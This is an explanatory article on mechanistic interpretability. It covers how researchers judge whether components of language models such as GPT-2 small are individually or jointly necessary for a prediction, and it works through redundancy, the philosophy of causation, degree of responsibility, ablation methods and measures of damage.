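# Redundant and necessary features in language model circuits, and how they relate to prediction confidence

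## What are features, circuits and necessity?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by describing its internal parts and how they work together. Researchers studying a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, usually propose that a particular set of parts causes some behaviour. They test this by removing the parts and checking whether the behaviour disappears. The results depend a good deal on how they remove the parts. Removing them one at a time often changes very little, even when removing them all together destroys the prediction. So it matters what "necessary" means, which depends on how a model arrives at a prediction.

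### From a prompt to a prediction

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use because of its modest size, also predicts "Mary". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, called its embedding. Twelve layers then process the vectors. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 3,072 neurons, which transforms the information at each position separately.

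All of these parts work by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as a "residual stream". It starts as the embedding; every head and every MLP layer reads from it and adds its own output back. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two steps:

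stream after attention = stream before + sum of the head outputs

stream after the layer = stream after attention + MLP output

After twelve layers, the stream at the last position is the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The model rescales this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

Since the last step is linear once the scale is known, the logit for "Mary" splits into the same terms as the stream. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, uses this to write a logit as an exact sum. Each unit's contribution is its activation (a single number) times the extent to which the vector it writes points toward the token. Contributions can be positive or negative, so some units raise the logit for "Mary" and others lower it. But the sum describes one completed run of the model. Subtracting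 an early head's term from the sum is not equivalent to removing the head, because later heads and MLP layers compute their outputs from what earlier ones wrote, so their terms would change too.

A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

probability of token t = exp(logit of t) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The margin is the predicted token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. If the margin falls below zero, the prediction changes. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its predicted token, which may differ from any confidence expressed in its output text.

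Margin and confidence are related but not interchangeable. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts of the Mary-and-John type. The correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3 percent of cases. A gap of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other. But the correct name's average probability was only 49 percent, so most of the remaining probability must have gone to tokens that are neither name. A margin of 3.56 limits confidence to at most 97 percent, but confidence can be much lower. The gap between the two names can also differ from the margin, since the strongest rival may be a third word.

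### Components and features

A component is any unit that a researcher can remove: a neuron, an attention head, one channel of a head, a whole MLP layer, or a feature. These units differ greatly in size. GPT-2 small has 156 components if we count heads and MLP layers, but 46,080 if we count single neurons and single attention channels, as Oskin does. Saying that a prediction "needs eight components" therefore means little unless the reader knows the unit.

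Individual neurons are hard to use as units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present, with more features than the vector has dimensions. The directions therefore have to overlap, so reading off one feature picks up some of the others. In this account, a feature is a direction in the activations that tends to stand for one thing, such as plural subjects or Polish surnames. Usage varies a little. For instance, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses the word only for the property of the input that the model represents, not for the direction.

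Nobody hands the researcher a list of these directions. The usual way to estimate them is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained to rebuild a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. In Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the dictionary has 64 times as many directions as the vector has dimensions, and the decomposition reads

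activation = sum of (feature strength × feature direction) + constant + error

The error term is whatever the dictionary fails to capture, which in their small model was 1 to 15 percent of the variance. A transcoder has nearly the same design, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and tries to reproduce that layer's output, again with few features active at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues explain that a sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder replaces a step of the computation, so one can trace a feature in an earlier layer to a feature in a later one.

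An attribution graph joins such features into a diagram of a single prediction. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the model's MLP layers with transcoder features. They then draw a node for each active feature, prompt token, leftover error and candidate output, and an edge for each direct effect of one node on another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph shows the strong contributors in the substitute model, which may work differently from the original. They therefore also perturb the features in the original model, and report that the results generally agree with the graph, with some deviations.

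The features themselves call for some caution. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature that can be described well in words may not be one the network uses. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Circuits, and the Mary-and-John task

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. The best-known example in a language model is Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). In the example prompt, Mary is the indirect object and John, who appears twice, is the subject. A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small does this with 26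 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads send the same signal by another route, with help from previous token heads. S-inhibition heads carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where they steer attention away from "John". There the three name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and head from zero. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues simulated each one attending fully to a name and looked at the tokens its output favoured. The name was among the top five more than 95 percent of the time, against less than 20 percent for an average head. Two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the model's score for the name they attend to. The remaining eight are backup name mover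 heads, which take over the copying when the regular name movers are removed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits GPT-2 small's successes and failures on the same task.

### Four claims about a component

An ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over other prompts, and then runs the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues call this a knockout. A single ablation removes one component, while a joint ablation removes several at once, up to the whole circuit. Researchers use these experiments, and the arithmetic of logits, to support four claims that are easy to confuse.

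A component contributes to a prediction if its term in the sum pushes toward the predicted token. Establishing this requires no ablation. The prediction's carrying set consists of the components with the largest contributions, added in order until they supply a fixed share of the net push, usually 90 percent.

A component is individually necessary if removing it alone changes the prediction. A component can contribute a lot to a prediction without being individually necessary. For example, if the top token leads the runner-up by three logits and an attention head supplies two of them, removing that head still leaves a lead of one logit, so the prediction stays the same even if the rest of the model doesn't adjust.

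A set of components is jointly necessary if removing all of them changes the prediction, whether or not removing any one of them would. The entire network is jointly necessary for everything it does, so the interesting sets are the small ones, especially the smallest flip set, which is the smallest set of components whose joint removal changes the predicted token.

Finally, a set of components is sufficient if it still produces the prediction after every other component in scope is removed. The scope differs between studies, so it needs to be stated. Wang and colleagues removed only attention heads and left every MLP layer running. Oskin removed both neurons and attention channels, but only at the position where the model makes the prediction, and left the processing of the rest of the prompt unchanged.

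Chang and Bergen (2025) note in *Bigram Subnetworks* that a circuit is necessary but not sufficient if it alone performs one step of a task, and sufficient but not necessary if it duplicates work done elsewhere.

These counts differed widely in a model that Oskin trained with GPT-2 small's architecture. The median carrying set had 53 components, removing 13 changed the prediction, and 8 were enough to produce it. Oskin describes the 13 as components that the prediction "cannot lose", but they are jointly rather than individually necessary. Oskin removed longer and longer runs of the top-ranked contributors until the predicted token changed, so removing a different, smaller set might also change the prediction.

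### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also introduced the three criteria researchers still use to judge circuits. M is the whole model, C is the proposed circuit, and F is the average logit difference between the correct name and the other one. F(C) is this difference when everything in scope outside the circuit is absent.

- Faithfulness: F(C) should be close to F(M).
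- Completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K should score about the same as the model without K.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other members such that, once K is gone, removing v makes a large difference.

They motivate completeness and minimality with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, either of which can give the answer. An explanation that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete, because removing that circuit leaves nothing in the explanation while the model still works. Minimality still allows the explanation to include both circuits. Removing a part of one circuit changes nothing while the other is intact, but it breaks the model once the other is gone, so the part belongs in the explanation.

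Faithfulness means that the circuit is a sufficient set. Completeness includes faithfulness (the case where K is empty) and also requires the circuit's components to be jointly necessary (the case where K is the whole circuit). Minimality requires each component to matter under some combination of other removals. A circuit can meet all three criteria even if no component is individually necessary, that is, if ablating any one component leaves the prediction intact.

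The IOI circuit did well on faithfulness, recovering 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though for some the effect was as small as 1 percent of the original score. The circuit did worst on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test exhaustively, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. They found no serious gap between circuit and model with random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found subsets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference.

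Later work often uses a simpler version of this test. Marks and colleagues measure completeness by removing the whole circuit once and seeing how much performance the rest of the model retains. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) similarly counts a circuit as complete if ablating it does as much damage as ablating everything in scope. These tests measure only joint necessity, so a circuit may pass them and fail the original. The 2026 paper also calls a component "or a collection of components" necessary when ablation brings the model's preference for the correct continuation close to zero, so it uses the same word for individual and joint necessity.

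### One at a time, or all together

Wang and colleagues' circuit consists only of attention heads, but they also tested the MLP layers. Removing any one MLP layer except the first did little harm to the task. Removing all eleven later layers together lowered the average logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. The eleven layers are therefore necessary as a group, although none appears necessary when removed alone.

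Attention heads can also be redundant. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) found that by the end of training, destroying a capability in models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters required removing at least three heads together. In small models or early in training, removing one or two was enough.

In a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not, which shows that the group matters. But as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) points out, a joint ablation like this doesn't show whether removing 17 neurons, or four, or a different four, would have been enough.

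The answer may also vary with the model's confidence. Oskin finds that confident predictions have smaller carrying sets. Yavuz, working with groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, looked for non-overlapping subsets that could each flip the model's answer when overwritten with activations from a related question. Yavuz found such subsets in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin, but calls this result exploratory because the cut-off was chosen after seeing some of the data. Whether confident predictions depend on fewer necessary components than uncertain ones still depends on which set is counted. A confident prediction usually has a larger margin to overcome, so it could have a small carrying set and still take more removals to overturn.

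## Why can removing each feature do little when removing all of them is fatal?

Ablating one component leaves the others working, and they may still be able to produce the answer. Whether they can depends on how the components combine, which is easiest to see in small made-up cases.

### AND, OR and additive arrangements

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when it receives both words. If either word is removed, the neuron stops responding. In this AND arrangement, each part is necessary, and removing both does no more damage than removing one. Components that work in series can also behave this way, such as when a later attention head relies on an earlier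 one.

In an OR arrangement, either of two parts is enough to produce the behavior, as in the imaginary model with two identical circuits. The parts are jointly necessary because removing both stops the behavior, but neither is necessary on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of backup attention heads, such as those in the Mary-and-John circuit.

In an additive arrangement, each component contributes its own amount to a total. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an ADDER gate. Removing any component lowers the total, and a sensitive enough measurement will detect the drop, but the predicted token stays the same until the margin falls below zero.

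### Five features and a margin of 5.5

Suppose that five features add 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 logits to a model's answer, while the rest of the model adds a fixed 2.5 logits to the strongest rival answer. Together the features add 8 logits, so the answer's margin over its rival is 5.5. Suppose also that removing a feature removes only the logits it adds.

| Features removed | Push that remains | Margin | Answer |
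|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5.5 | Stays |
| One of the 1s | 7 | 4.5 | Stays |
| The 2 | 6 | 3.5 | Stays |
| The 3 | 5 | 2.5 | Stays |
| The 3 and the 2 | 3 | 0.5 | Stays |
| The 3, the 2 and one of the 1s | 2 | −0.5 | Flips |
| All five | 0 | −2.5 | Flips |

Removing any one or two features doesn't flip the answer, since even the two largest take away only 5 of the 5.5 needed. A researcher who tested all five features and all ten pairs would find no feature or pair that the prediction depends on. Three of the ten possible triples do flip the answer, each consisting of the 3, the 2 and one of the 1s, so the smallest flip set has three members.

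The measured effect of removing a single feature depends on what the researcher records. Removing the 3-logit feature cuts the logit margin by more than half, but the change in probability looks much smaller. If the rival is the only other token with any real chance, the answer's probability starts at 99.6 percent and falls to 92.4 percent without the 3-logit feature, or to 98.9 percent without one of the 1-logit features. Removing all five features lowers it to 7.6 percent. A researcher who records only the predicted token sees no effect until the third removal.

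A set of features is sufficient here if its features' combined push exceeds 2.5. The minimal sufficient sets, which stop being sufficient if they lose any member, are {3}, {1, 1, 1} and three versions of {2, 1}, one for each of the 1s. Since {3} and {1, 1, 1} share no features, removing any one feature leaves at least one of these two sets intact.

### From sufficient sets to necessary ones

A component is individually necessary only if it belongs to every sufficient set of components. If some sufficient set excludes it, the model can lose that component and still have a sufficient set.

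The same reasoning applies to removing several components at once. The answer stays the same if at least one sufficient set remains intact, but flips if every sufficient set loses a member, because the remaining components can't produce the original answer. A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection, so the smallest flip set is a minimum hitting set of the sufficient sets.

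In the example, a flip set must contain the 3, because {3} has no other member. It must also contain either the 2 or all three 1s, to include a member of every version of {2, 1}, and at least one 1, to include a member of {1, 1, 1}. The smallest flip sets therefore consist of the 3, the 2 and any one of the 1s. The set {3, 1, 1, 1} also flips the answer. It is minimal, in the sense that putting back any one of its members would restore the answer, but it has one more member than the smallest flip sets.

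Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove this relation for circuits in general. They also prove its mirror image, that the smallest sufficient set is the smallest set that meets every flip set. Every flip set in the example contains the 3, and {3} is indeed the smallest sufficient set. So although the 3 is not individually necessary, no combination of other removals can flip the answer while the 3 remains. (Finding a minimum hitting set is an NP-complete problem, so it can become impractical in a large model.)

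Chen and colleagues reach a similar result for their gates. The smallest circuit that fully reproduces the model's output needs all the connections of each AND gate but only one connection from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage needs all the connections of each OR gate but only one from each AND gate. Both circuits need every additive connection, because Chen and colleagues want to preserve or destroy the whole effect. If only the predicted token matters, some of the additive terms are enough, as with the five features.

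These results depend on monotonicity, which is Hadad and colleagues' term for the assumption that adding components to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. The five features satisfy it because they all push the same way. Real circuits may violate it, since some components push against the answer, as the negative name mover heads do in GPT-2 small. Suppose three components push by 3, 1 and −1 against the same 2.5. The margin is 0.5, and removing the 1 flips the answer, so the 1 is individually necessary. But the 3 is sufficient by itself, so not every sufficient set includes the 1.

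Without monotonicity, the pattern can even reverse, so that removing one component does more harm than removing several. Hadad and colleagues construct a small network that combines its components by exclusive-or, a function whose output changes whenever any one input changes. One circuit in this network has three components and breaks if any one of them is removed, but removing a particular two together does no harm because those two had been cancelling each other out.

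### The redundancy ratio

A simple way to compare the two kinds of test is to divide one result by the other:

redundancy ratio = damage from removing the components together / sum of the damage from removing each one alone

Take two components that together supply 4 logits.

| Arrangement | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
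| Additive (2 each) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 4 | No finite value |

A ratio above 1 means that removing the components together does more damage than the sum of the single removals, because the components can compensate for one another. In a perfect OR arrangement, the single removals do nothing, so the formula divides by zero. In practice they usually do a little, and the ratio is large but finite. Independent, additive components produce a ratio of 1. A ratio below 1 means that the damage from the single removals overlaps. An AND arrangement of n components, for example, has a ratio of 1/n.

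*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applied this formula to Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov removed features singly, in pairs and in threes, and measured the effect on features in a later layer. The ratio was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway, which Kendiukhov reads as redundancy that deepens as more features are removed. The effects do overlap, but features that stood in for one another would have given ratios above 1. After two features of a triplet were removed, removing the third usually added almost nothing, whereas in an OR arrangement the last removal causes the whole effect. The features in each triplet also came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier ones may have worked partly through the later ones, as in an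 AND arrangement.

The ratio also depends on how damage is measured. For the five features, it is exactly 1 in logits (8 divided by 8). In probabilities, under the same two-token assumption, the single removals lower the probability by a total of 11.8 percentage points and the joint removal lowers it by 92, for a ratio of 7.8. If damage means a changed token, the single removals do no damage and the ratio has no finite value. A high ratio is therefore not enough to show that a model contains backups, since it may only reflect a threshold or plateau in the measure.

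A ratio of 1 also doesn't prove that components are independent. Suppose a model has one AND pair and one OR pair, each worth 4 logits. Removing either component of the AND pair lowers the logit by 4, removing either component of the OR pair lowers it by 0, and removing all four lowers it by 8. The single effects also sum to 8, so the ratio is 1, even though effects add only between the pairs, not within them.

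### Overdetermination in the philosophy of causation

Philosophers call the OR arrangement overdetermination, and it has long been a problem for the view that a cause is something that makes a difference. David Hume suggested in 1748 that a cause is an object without which its effect would never have existed, and David Lewis developed this idea into a full theory in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, in Lewis's theory, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second, and a cause is anything connected to its effect by a chain of such dependences.

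Suppose several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and any one of the shots would have been fatal. If any one assassin had held fire, the victim would still have died, so the death doesn't depend on any single one of them. Lewis set cases like this aside because he thought people have no clear judgement about them, which makes them a poor test of a theory.

Lewis took preemption more seriously. In these cases, one cause produces the effect, and a second would have produced it if the first hadn't. For example, two assassins take aim, and the second lowers his gun when he sees the first pull her trigger. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's decision, since the second would otherwise have fired. Lewis still counts her decision as a cause because a chain of dependence connects it to the death. The bullet in flight depends on her decision, and the death depends on the bullet,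 because by then the second assassin has given up.

They do not deal with Ned Hall's case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. The shattering never depends on Suzy's rock, because Billy's is always on its way.

In 2000 Lewis revised the theory so that a cause may affect when or how something happens, as well as whether it does. If Suzy's throw had been slightly different, the bottle would have shattered slightly differently, but a slight change to Billy's throw would have made no difference. The revised theory admits too many causes, however. In an example by Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain affects when the fire happens, but most people would not say that it caused the fire.

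Andreas and Günther (2022) start from a model that specifies how events depend on one another but not which events occurred. They add the candidate cause and check whether the effect follows. This test does not depend on what would have happened without the cause, and each of two overdetermining causes passes it.

### Degree of responsibility

Another response is to treat causation as a matter of degree. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, A is a cause of B if B would depend on A after some other changes to the situation, with restrictions that stop Billy's late throw from qualifying. Chockler and Halpern then count the changes:

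degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before A becomes critical. If a candidate wins 6–5, every supporter is critical, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is critical, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to assess fault tolerance in engineered systems, where a degree of 1/3 means the system can survive two simultaneous failures.

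In the five-feature example, every feature has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Removing the 3, the 2 and any one of the 1s flips the answer, but no pair of removals does. Each feature therefore becomes critical only after two others are gone, so k is 2. When monotonicity holds, a feature's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal flip set that contains it.

The measure handles redundancy well, since it gives credit to features that seem unimportant when ablated alone. But it ranks the 3 no higher than a 1. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises this, because the measure ignores how many of the relevant groups a member belongs to. It proposes using the Shapley value instead, a method from game theory for dividing credit. For the five features, this means removing them one at a time in every possible order and counting how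 often each one's removal flips the answer. Of the 120 orders, removing the 3 flips the answer in 60, the 2 in 30 and each of the 1s in 10, so their shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/12.

Degree of responsibility gives the number of removals a researcher would need, while the Shapley value is more useful for ranking components by importance. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that degree of responsibility broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

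*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also compares the underlying definition of causation with legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. All five features pass because each belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A feature would be individually necessary only if it belonged to every such set.

### Do single ablations miss causes in neural networks?

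Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has inherited the philosophers' problem because its usual causal test, changing one component and checking whether the output changes, applies the simple counterfactual theory. Mueller expects simultaneous redundant causes to be common in neural networks, though they may be rare in everyday life, because many neurons in a layer act at once and engineers can prune trained models heavily without much loss of performance.

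Mueller imagines two neurons that both excite a third, whose response levels off. Either one alone brings the third close to its maximum, so removing just one has little effect, and testing neurons one at a time would miss both. The two neurons can have different roles. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, but their effects could be nearly identical on a narrow set of questions about countries.

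Backup heads are a case of preemption, which Mueller considers easier to handle than redundant causes that act simultaneously. Ablation can identify the active head, and a second round with that head removed can identify the backup. When redundant causes act simultaneously, the first round identifies none of them, so researchers don't know where to look next.

Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter even when there are many to search, because the omissions may not be random. A model may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would then systematically overlook the more redundant kinds. Mueller accepts that the continuous effects in neural networks help reveal partial causes, but several neurons that drive a later one to similar values are still hard to find one at a time. Researchers also usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds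 some cut-off, which turns a continuous measurement into a yes-or-no one.

Each of the five features has a visible effect on the logits, but a cut-off of 1.5 logits would exclude the three features that contribute 1 logit each, even though together they are sufficient. Mueller concedes that multiple causes in neural networks are often additive in this way, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Single ablations could therefore miss causes, but the argument doesn't establish how much they miss in practice.

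Mueller recommends keeping counterfactual tests but using more kinds of them, including activating a component where it is normally inactive. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly recommend using both noising and denoising. Noising runs the model on the original prompt and replaces one component's activation with its activation from an altered prompt, which amounts to removing the component. Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt and restores one component's original activation. Noising finds both components in an AND arrangement, where both are needed, but neither in an OR arrangement, where either is enough. Denoising finds both in the OR arrangement and neither in the AND arrangement.

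Chen and colleagues build on Mueller's argument by using this contrast to classify connections as AND if only noising finds them, OR if only denoising finds them, and additive if both do. They tested this on GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John task, removing one or two connections into the same component and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect.

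Noising had already missed the OR connections, so their weak single effects are expected, and the experiment is mainly a check that the sorting is consistent. More informatively, the connections of an OR gate came almost exclusively from components with the same function, as one would expect of interchangeable parts, while those of an AND gate typically came from components with different functions. How common each type is remains less clear, because one search method found nearly equal numbers of OR, AND and additive connections, and another found far more additive ones.

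Using both tests doesn't solve the problem if the researcher looks only at the predicted token. In the five-feature example, noising identifies no features because removing any one leaves the answer unchanged. Denoising starts with all five features removed and a margin of −2.5. Restoring the 3 brings the answer back, but restoring the 2 or one of the 1s does not. Together, the tests identify only the 3, even though every smallest flip set also includes the 2.

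## How is a component removed, and how is the damage measured?

Removing a component from a real model is more complicated than in the five-feature example, where removing a feature took away only the logits it added. An attention head always writes some vector to the residual stream, and later layers compute with whatever is there, so a researcher who removes the head has to choose another vector to replace its output. The researcher also has to choose how to measure the damage to the prediction, and either choice can change the result.

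### Zero, mean and resampled values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage caused by replacing a component's output with another value. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may carry false information or be inconsistent with other components' outputs, so that later layers may receive a combination that never came up in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance, but the damage measured in an ordinary ablation includes both.

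Zero ablation replaces the component's output with a vector of zeros. This needs no other data, but it assumes that zero is a neutral value. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that there is no reason to expect this. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, the later layers will have learned to work with that vector present. Zeroing the head removes that vector as well as any information about the current prompt.

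Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts, which preserves whatever is constant across the set and removes what varies. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show the effect of preserving constant information in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. It uses one of its connections only for information about position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing this connection destroys the information, while substituting its value from another input preserves it. The connection is therefore necessary under zero ablation but not under substitution, and which answer is right depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task. On the Mary-and-John task, zero ablation tests for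 the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while averaging over similar prompts leaves that mechanism intact and tests only how the model picks the name.

An average can also be a vector that the component never produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that mean ablation can push a model outside its normal range, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation the model needs. The researchers still used it because a stricter test was much harder to pass, and because patching in activations from other prompts gave good scores but unsatisfying circuits.

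Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. The component really does produce this value, but it carries information about the wrong prompt. If a name mover head's replacement output comes from a sentence about Alice, it may push the model toward "Alice", and the measured damage will include that push. Counterfactual ablation reduces this mismatch by using a prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the names. However, researchers have to design these prompt pairs for each task, and the parts the prompts share may leave useful information in place. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places zero, mean and resampled values on a single scale of how much signal they remove.

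### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose replacing the component's output with the constant vector that does the least damage over the whole task:

optimal value = the constant a that minimises the average loss when the component is set to a

The loss here is the difference between the altered model's output and the original model's. No formula gives the best constant, so the constant starts at the mean and is improved by gradient descent.

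Li and Janson also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss than optimal ablation. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The average loss of a random choice is a weighted average of the constants' losses, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose their values independently of the prompt, so they do at least as much damage as optimal ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to spoofing, since the optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do.

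The excess is large. For the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0 percent of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7 percent of that under resampling and 11.1 percent of that under zeroing. The methods also ranked components differently. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with about 0.83 for the mean and resample rankings and 0.590 for the zeroing ranking.

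Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without the component's information about the prompt. If every prompt in the task had the answer "Mary", the constant replacing the output of a head that normally copies the name could supply "Mary", and the head would seem unimportant. Li and Janson also concede that the method does not entirely eliminate spoofing, because every possible constant may carry some false information.

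### Removing a feature

Features need different treatment because a sparse autoencoder's features add up to the activation only approximately, leaving an error term. To remove a set of features, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts only their terms from the activation h. Each term is a feature's strength f times its direction d, also called its decoder direction:

new h = h − sum of (f × d) over the removed features

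The autoencoder's reconstruction error stays in place when a feature is removed. Encoding the activation, setting the feature's strength to zero and inserting the decoded result into the model would also delete the error, so a comparison with the original run would measure the loss of both. The error can be the larger of the two. In Li and Subramani's tests on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, the autoencoders left 6 percent of the variance unexplained at layer 0 but 53 percent at layer 22.

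Li and Subramani therefore calculate the error on the unaltered prompt and add it back, so that the model's output is unchanged until they remove a feature. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, instead leave the error out of both runs and compare the full reconstruction with the reconstruction minus one feature. In both methods, removing the feature subtracts the same f × d at that layer. The effect on the logits may still differ, since later layers are nonlinear and Hoang and colleagues' runs start from a less accurate activation. Adding the error back has a drawback too, because the error carries information from the unaltered run. Some of the original signal may therefore survive however many features the researcher removes, which could make a group of features look less necessary than it is.

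Researchers can also choose between zero and mean ablation for features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tests both, setting a feature's strength either to zero or to its average on the task. Zero is a less arbitrary value for a feature than for an attention head, because most features are inactive on most text. The choice still matters on a narrow task, where a feature's strength might always be close to 5. Replacing it with the average would then change almost nothing, while setting it to zero would remove the feature completely.

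### Measures of damage

The main measures are the fall in the answer's logit, the fall in its margin or probability, whether the predicted token changes, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is a token's original probability and q its probability after the ablation, then

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Two imaginary removals from a three-token vocabulary show how the measures can disagree:

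| | Original | Removal A | Removal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's probability | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| First rival's probability | 20% | 35% | 10% |
| Second rival's probability | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Margin | 1.10 | 0.54 | 2.08 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Predicted token | Answer | Answer | Answer |

Removal A halves the margin but leaves the answer's probability unchanged. Removal B strengthens the answer but still has a positive KL divergence, because KL divergence measures any change, helpful or harmful. Neither removal changes the predicted token. Probability also changes little when the margin is large, as in the five-feature example.

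The raw logit is the least reliable measure because the model's final normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size before computing the logits. Oskin explains that removing components shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which inflates every logit.

Suppose the answer has a logit of 12 and its strongest rival has a logit of 9. Removing a component lowers the answer's logit by 0.2, but also shrinks the stream enough to multiply all the logits by 1.05. The answer's logit rises to 12.39, as though the component had been suppressing it, while the margin falls from 3 to 2.94. Oskin treats the inflation as an equal shift in every logit, which would cancel out of the margin exactly. Multiplication does distort the margin, which would otherwise have fallen to 2.8, and it could completely mask a smaller loss. But the distortion is proportional to the margin,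 which is much smaller than the logit, and it can't change which token has the highest logit.

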